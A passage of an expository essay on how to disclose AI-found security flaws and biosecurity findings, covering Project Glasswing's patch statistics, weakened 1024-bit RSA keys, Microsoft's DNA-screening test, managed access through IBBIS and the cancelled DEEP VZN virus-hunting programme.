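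If overlap is rising, Rescorla's objection is weaker than it was in 2005. An AGI far ahead of all other systems is a partial exception, because it may find flaws that nobody else could find for years. Its operator could check this by having a weaker, publicly available model search the same code. If that model finds the flaw, attackers may soon find it too, and the repair is urgent. If it doesn't, there may be time to prepare a quieter repair, although the flaw will become easier to find as public models improve.

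### Old systems that can't take the fix

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting messages and signing files. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a key, and longer keys make this harder. American standards disallowed 1024-bit keys for new government signatures after 2013, but some old systems still rely on them.

*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents and the cryptographers working with them found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA keys. One makes it easier to forge signatures, and the other makes it easier to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more, which modern systems use, remain secure. According to a Russian-language report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), the forgery method is about 1,600 times better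 than the best earlier attack in certain conditions. When an attacker wants many keys, the factoring method cuts the average work for each additional key by a factor of about 30.

The research was meant to help people judge which encryption they can still trust, but the owner of an old device may not be able to act on it. Suppose a manufacturer built a 1024-bit key into a chip that nobody can rewrite, so that the device would accept only updates with a genuine signature. If an attacker can forge the signature, an ordinary update won't fix the problem, because the device will check every later update against the same key. Somebody has to replace the device or disconnect it.

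The added danger may be modest. Experts had advised against 1024-bit keys for years, and others were making progress on attacks. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September 2026 to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. That took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, so well-funded groups could carry out such attacks, but most criminals still couldn't afford them. Research that makes these attacks much cheaper could let more people carry them out. Publishing it helps most if the owners of old devices get a warning first.

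Anthropic and OpenAI did give advance warning of some other encryption weaknesses. In WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, the companies say their unreleased models separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption, and that they told the American government. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and plan to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Keeping the details private gives others time to switch too, as long as nobody else finds the weaknesses first. The two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, which is a reason not to count on that for long, even if they didn't find the same ones.

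### Keeping back the details

The usual remedy in software is coordinated disclosure. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the maintainers, who write and release a patch. The finder publishes the details later, so that users have time to install the patch. According to Anthropic, the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish it sooner. The 90-day deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring reports.

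A fixed deadline works badly when an AI produces reports faster than maintainers can handle them. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws and ten repairs a week, the maintainers would fix about 130 in 90 days, and the finder would then publish details of the other 870. An operator could avoid this by extending the deadline, which weakens the pressure on maintainers, or by searching more slowly.

Waiting another 45 days after the patch also protects users less than it used to, since an AI can often work out the flaw from the code. When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' written explanations from the patches, the stronger model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, and the weaker model's from 47% to 36%. Vague explanations therefore help somewhat, but they make it harder for system administrators to see which updates are urgent.

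Sometimes the fixed code becomes public before the official patch. Hindustan Times reports that in the PHP case, someone published an early copy of the fixed code and a video of an attack before the release on 21 October. Attackers could start comparing versions before users had a patch to install. Open-source maintainers can reduce this risk by preparing security fixes in a private copy of the code and publishing them only when the release is ready.

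A finder who wants credit or needs to prove how much work an AI has done can publish a hash commitment instead of the details. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always produces the same string, but the only practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess it. The finder publishes the string now and the text later, and anyone can check that they match.

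Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 of these commitments in November 2026. Before the company reports a flaw to the maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a date. The entry shows the flaw's severity after the report, and the project and type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how many unfixed flaws a company knows about without learning where they are. The dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so outsiders can be sure only that a finding existed by the time they saw its hash.

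A hash can also give away a text that is easy to guess. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper on 29 November 2026, and somebody had recovered the title by the next morning. Hoskinson said he had been briefed on the paper. Adding a long random string, called a salt, to the text before hashing it prevents this kind of guessing. A commitment mainly helps by removing one reason to publish a flaw's details early, and even a perfect one doesn't make the flaw harder to exploit.

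### Releasing every fix at once

Products often share a flaw, and a fix for one can expose the others. Linux developers usually fix the main version of the kernel first. Other people then copy the fix into older versions, and the makers of systems such as Ubuntu and Android copy it into theirs. Attackers can study the first fix while users of those other versions are still waiting for it. If everyone released the fix on the same day, attackers would lose that head start.

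In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. On 8 July many suppliers together released a general improvement that made several attacks harder, so the fix didn't reveal exactly what Kaminsky had found. He asked other experts not to speculate in public for a month, but one of them guessed the main idea, and the details were online within two weeks. Ten years later, chip and software companies announced the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws six days earlier than planned because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux.

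In both cases the flaw stayed secret long enough for suppliers to prepare their fixes, but the secrecy ended soon after the first fixes became public. With AI, guessing the flaw may take minutes. Releasing fixes simultaneously is still worth the effort because most users can protect themselves from the first day, but a leak becomes more likely as more suppliers have to know in advance.

### Faster updates and fewer flaws

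Automatic updates reduce *P*, the harm after a patch, without requiring anyone to keep a secret, but they can't help devices their makers no longer support. According to Hindustan Times, Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October 2026 were older models that no longer received patches. A company that runs an online service can change the code on its own servers without sending a patch to anyone, so attackers have no new version to compare with the old one.

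Removing a whole class of flaws avoids much of the problem, because developers don't have to find each flaw and publish a separate fix for it. Of the 100 Linux flaws that Pu and colleagues tested, 98 were memory errors, in which a program uses memory outside the space set aside for it or memory that it has already released. The proportion is high partly because the reward programme attracts people who specialise in such attacks. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most errors of both kinds, although some kernel code has to bypass Rust's checks to control the hardware. An AGI that rewrote the most exposed parts of the kernel in Rust could remove many flaws that nobody had found, and because the rewrite would replace thousands of lines, it wouldn't show attackers where any one flaw had been.

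Memory-safe languages would do less against exploit_agent, which attacked web applications. Many web application flaws come from treating a visitor's text as a command or failing to check what the visitor is allowed to do. Developers can also prevent some whole classes of these flaws, for example by using database tools that always keep commands separate from text. An AGI could make such changes across thousands of websites, but their owners would still have to install the new versions.

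## What happens when biological defence requires knowledge of the attack?

Clean air protects people against germs that nobody has studied, but some biological defences work only if somebody has already described the attack. An attacker could also learn from that description, whether it is a list of dangerous genetic sequences, a record of what screening software misses, or a forecast of which animal viruses could spread among people.

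### Lists, tests and forecasts

Official lists give only limited help in deciding which sequences of concern screening software should look for. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts only 63 entries on the main American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* points out that governments don't organise such lists by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group of DNA companies, therefore compiles a shared database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to agree on what screening systems should catch. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from the name of a notorious pathogen and more from a database showing which parts of its genome do the harm, but the people who write the software need that detail.

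A list can't cover sequences unlike any on it, so *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would instead predict what a sequence does, though this software would need guarding too.

A test of screening software produces a record of the dangerous orders that got through. Companies need this record to repair the software, and until they have repaired it, the record is as sensitive as a list of unfixed software flaws.

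Forecasts raise the same problem. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how researchers used AI models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which versions of the virus would thrive or escape immunity, which helped them develop vaccines and treatments. If someone ranked such predictions by danger, the versions at the top would be of most interest to both vaccine designers and attackers.

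### Microsoft's test of DNA screening

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says he and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, wanted to know whether AI tools for designing proteins could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. They also wanted to know whether they could then work quietly with the right people to update the software.

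Wittmann and his co-authors started with one toxin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run thousands of redesigned versions of it through their screening software, which failed to flag them. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins of concern (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) and produced about 70,000 designs. The makers of the screening software updated their tools and ran them again. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

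The published screening figures are easy to misread. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the designs before the update (missing about 77%), and that the tools flagged 72% on average after it (missing 28%). Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, however, puts the share missed after the update at about 3%. The 28% seems to refer to all the designs, and the 3% to those most likely to work. Many of the redesigned proteins probably wouldn't work, and Wittmann explains in a Microsoft podcast that the team mainly wanted the software to catch the ones most likely to. The 77% comes from a single tool, and the tools varied widely, so it isn't a fair baseline for either average.

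The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University calls this an important limitation because many of the designs may be impossible or too difficult to make in useful quantities. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the updated software. They also report a harder test in which the updated tools largely remained effective, although two of the four needed further upgrades first. However, they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

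### The order in which people found out

Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The team spent the rest of a roughly ten-month period testing whether the fix worked for other proteins and getting it to companies. During that time, knowledge of the weakness spread in stages.

1. The two DNA companies learned of it in late 2023, when they ran the first test.
2. The team showed its results to a few trusted contacts, including officials at the White House science office. One of them called it the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity.
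3. In about July 2024, the team told the IGSC's members worldwide, and gave them the fix at the same time.
4. A preprint with many details left out appeared in December 2024.
5. The *Science* paper followed in October 2025, about fifteen months after the companies had learned of the fix.

Jacob Beal, who worked on the updated software, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. The ease of repeating it also matters to whether they should have run the test at all. If an expert could do it in hours, an attacker with similar skills might well have found the weakness independently, and keeping quiet would have left the companies unprepared.

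However, James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and chairs the IGSC, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. The test therefore seems to have guarded mainly against a future threat. Such a test is easier to justify when the fix takes two weeks than when it takes years.

The update was relatively easy to distribute because few organisations had to install it. The IGSC has just over forty members, whereas a repair to the Linux kernel has to reach millions of machines. Companies outside the IGSC were harder to reach.

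### Managed access to the results

The team still had to decide what to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint because the methods and failures could guide an attacker. The team withheld the most sensitive details, and the reviewers at *Science* asked for some of them.

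The compromise was managed access, which gives sensitive data, tools or results only to vetted people who need them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material that the paper leaves out. Researchers who want it have to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

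Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that the team asked, for each piece of data, whether making it public would change the risk at all. They sorted the material that might help an attacker into three tiers:

- The redesigned sequences might save an attacker some effort.
- The sequences together with the results, which show whether the software flagged each one, would save more.
- The complete code might help a great deal.

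Publishing a 3% failure rate is much less dangerous than publishing a table of the designs that make up the 3%. The team judged each item by the risk it would add, which let them release more as well as less, and the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the preprint had left out. Alexanian says AI developers found the work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, which had often included little data.

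IBBIS's requirements for access to the data are fairly modest. Applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS gives reasons to those it turns down and lets them reply. But an independent critic still has to ask permission before checking the central result, and judging by its published description, the committee includes nobody whose job is to find fault with the study. A second group without ties to the DNA industry could repeat the most important tests and publish a short verdict, which would restore some of the lost scrutiny without releasing the data.

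The scheme also took a long time to set up. Wittmann says the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to release. Diggans wants a similar study every six months, because the design tools in this one were already two years old when it came out. On that schedule, three more studies would be due in the time the team took to decide how to publish the first. The participants expect later projects to move faster by copying the arrangement.

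Managed access protects only what an attacker can't easily recreate. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. If an experiment was done with open tools, restricting access to its results delays a skilled attacker but may not stop them.

### DEEP VZN and the search for the next pandemic virus

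In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses, or DEEP VZN. Zoonoses are diseases that people catch from animals. Washington State University (WSU) led the project, which had a budget of about $125 million over five years. WSU (2021) said it would help partner countries to detect and characterise unknown viruses safely, so that the world could identify and prevent future pandemics. DEEP VZN followed PREDICT, a USAID programme that had run for a decade.

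Supporters of virus discovery hope it will lead to fewer infections from animals, as well as a head start on vaccines. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Hunting for the Next Pandemic Virus*, software can now pick out the newly discovered animal viruses that seem to pose the greatest risk to people. If health officials knew which animals carried these viruses, they could try to keep people away from them.

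The biologist Kevin Esvelt criticised this plan before a congressional subcommittee two months after the launch. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt (2021) argued that identifying a virus capable of causing a pandemic would give attackers a blueprint, whatever the researchers intended. He thinks perhaps a few hundred of the millions of viruses in nature could cause a pandemic. An attacker who doesn't know which ones has little reason to try any. He estimates that thousands of people have the skills to make a virus once scientists have identified it, so not knowing which virus to make is the main thing holding attackers back.

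Esvelt rejected, for pandemic viruses, the common argument that defenders should do the research first because attackers will do it anyway. Leading scientists had spent well over $100 million on the search without finding a truly credible threat, and small groups couldn't match that effort. Powerful countries have little use for a weapon that would also kill their own people. He concluded that if the United States and its allies stopped looking, probably nobody else would succeed for some years, which would give defenders time to prepare.

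He also doubted the benefits. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, so knowing the virus in advance would save almost no design time. The slow part is testing, and developers can't run an ordinary trial to see whether a vaccine prevents a disease that nobody has caught.

Esvelt wanted to keep programmes that monitor places where people and animals meet, and to move money from laboratory tests of new viruses to early warning. He estimated that the tests he opposed made up considerably less than 1% of virology. In effect, he proposed splitting DEEP VZN's work into a part that would help mainly defenders and a part that would help both sides.

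The evidence on the benefits of collecting wild viruses is mixed. KERA News (2023) reports that the American government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars since 2009 on trapping wild animals and cataloguing their viruses, but this work didn't catch the COVID-19 virus before it spread. That is only one failure, though a very large one. In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined field research on viruses. It found that the research helps officials respond to outbreaks and has some ability to predict them, but that its success in preventing them is hard to show. US Right to Know's *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright as saying that such programmes have no practical civilian benefit. GAO's findings suggest that this is too strong.

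The DEEP VZN project ended before its fieldwork began. BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic* reports that in December 2021 two White House officials, one of them Jason Matheny, privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to close it. Power eventually promised a review. In July 2023 USAID quietly told Senate aides that it was shutting the project down, and the public learned of this from *The BMJ* that September. According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, the project had been due to train staff in twelve countries and had been allocated only about a tenth of its promised money.

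USAID said the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming", which doesn't make clear how much the fear of misuse mattered. US Right to Know reports that White House offices worried that foreign weapons makers could exploit the data. Other critics worried more that a researcher might catch a virus and start an outbreak. Senator James Risch, who says in Vote Smart's *Risch on termination of virus hunting program* that he had held up all the project's funding, complained mainly of weak oversight. USAID made its decision about nine months before GAO published its assessment, so it acted without the best available review of what such research achieves.

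### Could the benefits outweigh the leak?

The small model from earlier can show what this dispute depends on, again with numbers that are only illustrative. Suppose a published ranking of viruses creates a 2% yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic, and defences against those viruses take five years to deploy and then remove nine-tenths of the danger. Over ten years the ranking adds 5 × 2% + 5 × 0.2%, or 11 percentage points of risk.

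Esvelt estimates that natural pandemics occur about once every twenty years, or a 5% chance each year. If the ranking also helps to prevent a share *s* of natural pandemics once the defences are in use, it removes 5 × 5% × *s*, or 25*s* percentage points of risk. Publishing it is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is at least 44%. If the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic is only 0.5%, the ranking adds 2.75 points and *s* has to be at least 11%.

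Nobody knows the right numbers, and the calculation treats every pandemic as equally bad. But anyone who thinks researchers can rarely pick out the right virus among millions should reject the ranking in both cases, while someone who expects good predictions and few capable attackers could reasonably accept it.

An AGI might predict dangerous viruses far better than people have, which would raise *s*. However, Esvelt's case for waiting depends on the search being hard, and he assumed in 2021 that only laboratory tests could make a prediction convincing. If an AGI's predictions were reliable enough to trust without those tests, its ranking would be dangerous as soon as the AGI produced it. If attackers were also likely to have a similar system soon, withholding the ranking would delay them less. An operator could still postpone the ranking until broad detection and protective equipment were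 in use.

### Who should decide?

In both cases, a small group made the decision privately. Microsoft chose which experts to consult, and USAID kept its retreat quiet for weeks. Similar arguments continue over research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to understand them. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that this research has advanced scientific understanding but that experts disagree about its practical benefits. GAO wants the US health department to publish more about how it judges the risks.

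AI companies now face the same question about their own products. In 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to trusted partners. A spokesperson says this lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk, according to a news story that Currier reproduces on an ethics blog. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thinks developers restrict such models because they are genuinely worried about what the models can do. The story calls the trend concerning and raises the question of whether private companies should make these decisions.

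A company that waited for public agreement might deny vaccine researchers a useful tool for years. But a company that decides alone can favour its customers, and a scientist without the right connections may never get access. IBBIS offers a partial answer, since an organisation that doesn't sell the technology reviews requests and has to explain its refusals.

### What each remedy costs

An operator planning defensive work in biology has at least four ways to limit what attackers learn from it.

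| Remedy | What it requires | Cost to scientific checking | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | A trusted reviewer and secure storage | Outsiders need permission to repeat the work | Long to set up, then a delay for each request |
| Fix before finding | A fix that a fairly small group can install | Nobody outside the group can check the work until publication | Publication waits for the fix, but protection doesn't |
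| Splitting the task | Parts that are useful separately | Few people can check how the parts fit together | Slower work and more coordination |
| Attack-agnostic defence | A defence that doesn't depend on the particular threat | Almost none | No delay for secrecy, but often slow to build |

Microsoft could release a fix before disclosing the finding because a fix existed. Protecting people from the viruses that DEEP VZN singled out would have required a separate vaccine for each virus or family, and each vaccine would have taken years to test. When an operator can't say what the fix would be or who would deploy it, promising to publish after the fix amounts to keeping the finding secret indefinitely.

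Splitting a task means dividing it so that nobody receives the whole. Suppose an AGI tests screening software. One team stores the designs under code numbers, a DNA company reports which numbers its software flagged, and the public sees only the percentages. A thief would need both the designs and the results to learn which designs got through. If a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into each store, and the two break-ins are independent, the chance of getting both is 1%. But if one administrator's password opens both stores, the chance of getting both goes back up to 10%.

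Cryptography can automate part of this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening system that preserves privacy. In principle, such methods let a company check a DNA order against a list of hazardous sequences without revealing the order or seeing the list. They don't make the list more complete, and the system's makers expect advances in protein design to gradually undermine screening.

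The main difficulty with splitting the work is that somebody eventually has to join the parts. For example, the engineers who repair the screening software need to see the designs it missed. In virus research, the dangerous product is the final ranking, so dividing the steps that lead to it protects only the drafts. Dividing an AGI's work among several copies is a weaker safeguard than dividing it among people, because a copy that can do one part may be able to work out the rest.

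Secrecy between colleagues also slows work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the young technicians who ran calculations at Los Alamos during the Second World War at first didn't know what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, partly because they began inventing better methods. Changes in how they organised the work may explain some of the difference, but people who don't know what a task is for can't easily notice when a result makes no sense.

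An operator could try to avoid the problem by letting the AGI find the gap, write the fix and delete the dangerous designs without showing them to anyone. This would be very fast, but nobody could confirm that the fix worked or that the AGI had deleted the designs. Automatic tests of the fix might not be enough, because people who checked AI-written software patches have rejected many that passed such tests. At least a few vetted reviewers should see the evidence before the operator destroys it.

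Defences that don't require knowledge of the attack avoid most of these problems, since engineers can publish every test of an air filter. However, these defences don't replace screening. Early warning of outbreaks does little against toxins, for example, because toxins don't spread from person to person.

Feldman and Feldman favour another way to rely less on recognising threats in advance. They want AI systems that design treatments on demand, laboratories that test thousands of candidates in parallel, and factories that can switch to emergency production within days. But to train and test the AI systems, they propose shared collections of data on known and hypothetical viral strains, including measurements of toxicity and immune response. They would restrict access to certified laboratories and trusted partners, because such a collection would be at least as useful to an attacker as a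 screening list.

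## How long do software fixes take to reach users?

In the small model, the adoption lag, *L*, is a single number. For a software flaw, it is the total time taken by five stages: confirming that the flaw is real, reporting it to the program's maintainers, writing a fix, releasing it, and waiting for everyone who runs the program to install the new version. A flaw can wait for weeks at any stage.

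Much of the public evidence about these delays comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026.

### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic judged its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to defenders first through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source groups to help maintainers respond. In June it offered access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The project is close to a real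 defence-first queue, because Anthropic put a powerful model to work on patching before offering anything similar to the public.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes the totals on a dashboard. Each finding starts as a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without this review, often at the maintainers' request.

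The table compares Anthropic's totals from six weeks after the launch with Anthropic's totals from November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
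| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. In an average week between those dates, the number of candidates grew by about 640, outside firms reviewed about 190, the number of reports grew by about 150, and maintainers patched about 23 flaws. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still outstanding, even if Anthropic sent no more. The actual work is smaller, because some reports will turn out to be false alarms or flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. But maintainers also seem to be falling behind in acknowledging reports. They had acknowledged 91% by May and only 71% by November.

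### Confirming that a flaw is real

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the main constraint on the company's work is the number of people available to check findings. Even confirmed flaws may take some time to reach maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports after the firms' review. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic says it also knows of many real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. The list of flaws that a thief could steal is therefore longer than the number of unpatched reports suggests.

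Other people sometimes fix a flaw during this wait. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

If Anthropic skipped the checking, the maintainers would have to do it. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source projects, estimates that evaluating one report may take hours or days. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate, and he stopped paying rewards for reports. If each report took a day to check, he would have spent more than 20 days checking reports for each real flaw he found. Outside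 firms confirm 94% of Claude's findings, and at that rate he would spend just over a day.

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans projects that opt in, for free, and sends them the results without human review. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of 97 findings in which 85 met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Those results are much better than what curl was getting in 2025, although curl's later experience with Anthropic's reports was worse.

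Maintainers also need to know which reports to read first. The outside firms gave a flaw exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of cases, but maintainers tended to give lower ratings. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers called 51.3% critical or high. A volunteer who relied on Claude's ratings would have to treat nearly every flaw as urgent. Maintainers know more about how people use their program, and may be aware, for example, that the faulty code almost never runs.

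### Deadlines and the time it takes to write a fix

In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the average presumably covers only those 75. Averaging only the finished patches makes patching look faster than it is. Suppose half of all flaws take two weeks to patch and the other half take a year. After six weeks, the average would be two weeks, because none of the slow patches would be finished.

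Anthropic nevertheless plans to give maintainers less time. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports on 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and to include a suggested patch where it can.

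A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon, and there is some evidence that they might. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, have repeatedly seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found. But most of the flaws in Anthropic's November total had no patch, so unless maintainers get much faster, the new deadlines will often expire before a fix exists. The promise to pace reports would help, but flaws would then wait on Anthropic's list instead of the maintainers'.

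### Did maintainers fix 629 flaws or 217?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since its launch and is its most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. He also points to 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real.

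Garrity's 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, the public list of hash commitments for individual findings, while the 629 is a total on the dashboard. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total includes every flaw for which a patch has appeared since the report, but Anthropic doesn't identify a flaw in the ledger until its disclosure period ends. The 629 could therefore include a flaw that maintainers patched in late October, even if its ledger entry showed only that Anthropic had reported it.

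The ledger's numbers fit this explanation. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the 7,349 entries. Without duplicates and withdrawn findings, 5,276 remain. Anthropic had not yet reported 193 of these, had reported 4,866 and had marked 217 as fixed. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. Most of the other 412 fixes probably belong to entries still marked as reported in the ledger. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't state it directly in its definitions.

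The disclosure period can't explain the whole difference, though. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic would normally publish details about 45 days after a patch, so it should have marked most of those 421 as fixed in the ledger by 2 November. Anthropic may have extended some deadlines. It may also have failed to update some entries, since Garrity says it revises the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. He is right that the records don't match, but 217 is almost certainly too low a count of fixes. He has himself traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work.

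In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, so he is less convincing when he takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The number of duplicates jumped suddenly because Anthropic marked many of them at once in the November update and removed them from its totals. Maintainers who had to read about the same flaw twice still lost time.

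Even if accurate, the 94.2% figure is also a weak measure of how useful the reports are. It covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and counts a finding as real even if it was a duplicate or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Nearly two-thirds of the reports were sent without that review. According to VulnCheck, the curl project had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. This is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but it shows that maintainers may reject most of the reports they assess when nobody checks the findings first.

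VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws it has traced. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because attackers would also leave a flaw alone if maintainers fixed it before anyone else found it, which is the purpose of the project. A low figure is also normal. According to Hackaday, the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, or about 0.2%, as known to have been used in attacks.

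Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells information that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first and Anthropic sells the models that find them. Bruce Schneier, an independent security expert, also had doubts. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he found the small number of patches odd and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for others to check its claims.

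### Fixes that nobody has counted

The dashboard covers only Anthropic's open-source work. Partners repair their own products without publicly reporting each fix, so neither 217 nor 629 measures what Glasswing as a whole has achieved.

Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's open-source search added 5,500 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says that the figures come from 33 survey reports and that fewer than half of the organisations gave a number of patches, often because they were still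 working on repairs.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. This is hard to check, since the organisations that answer such a survey may not be typical. But at least one public result is impressive. Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

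Even so, Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easy, and most of the remaining work came after they were found.

### Why some organisations are faster

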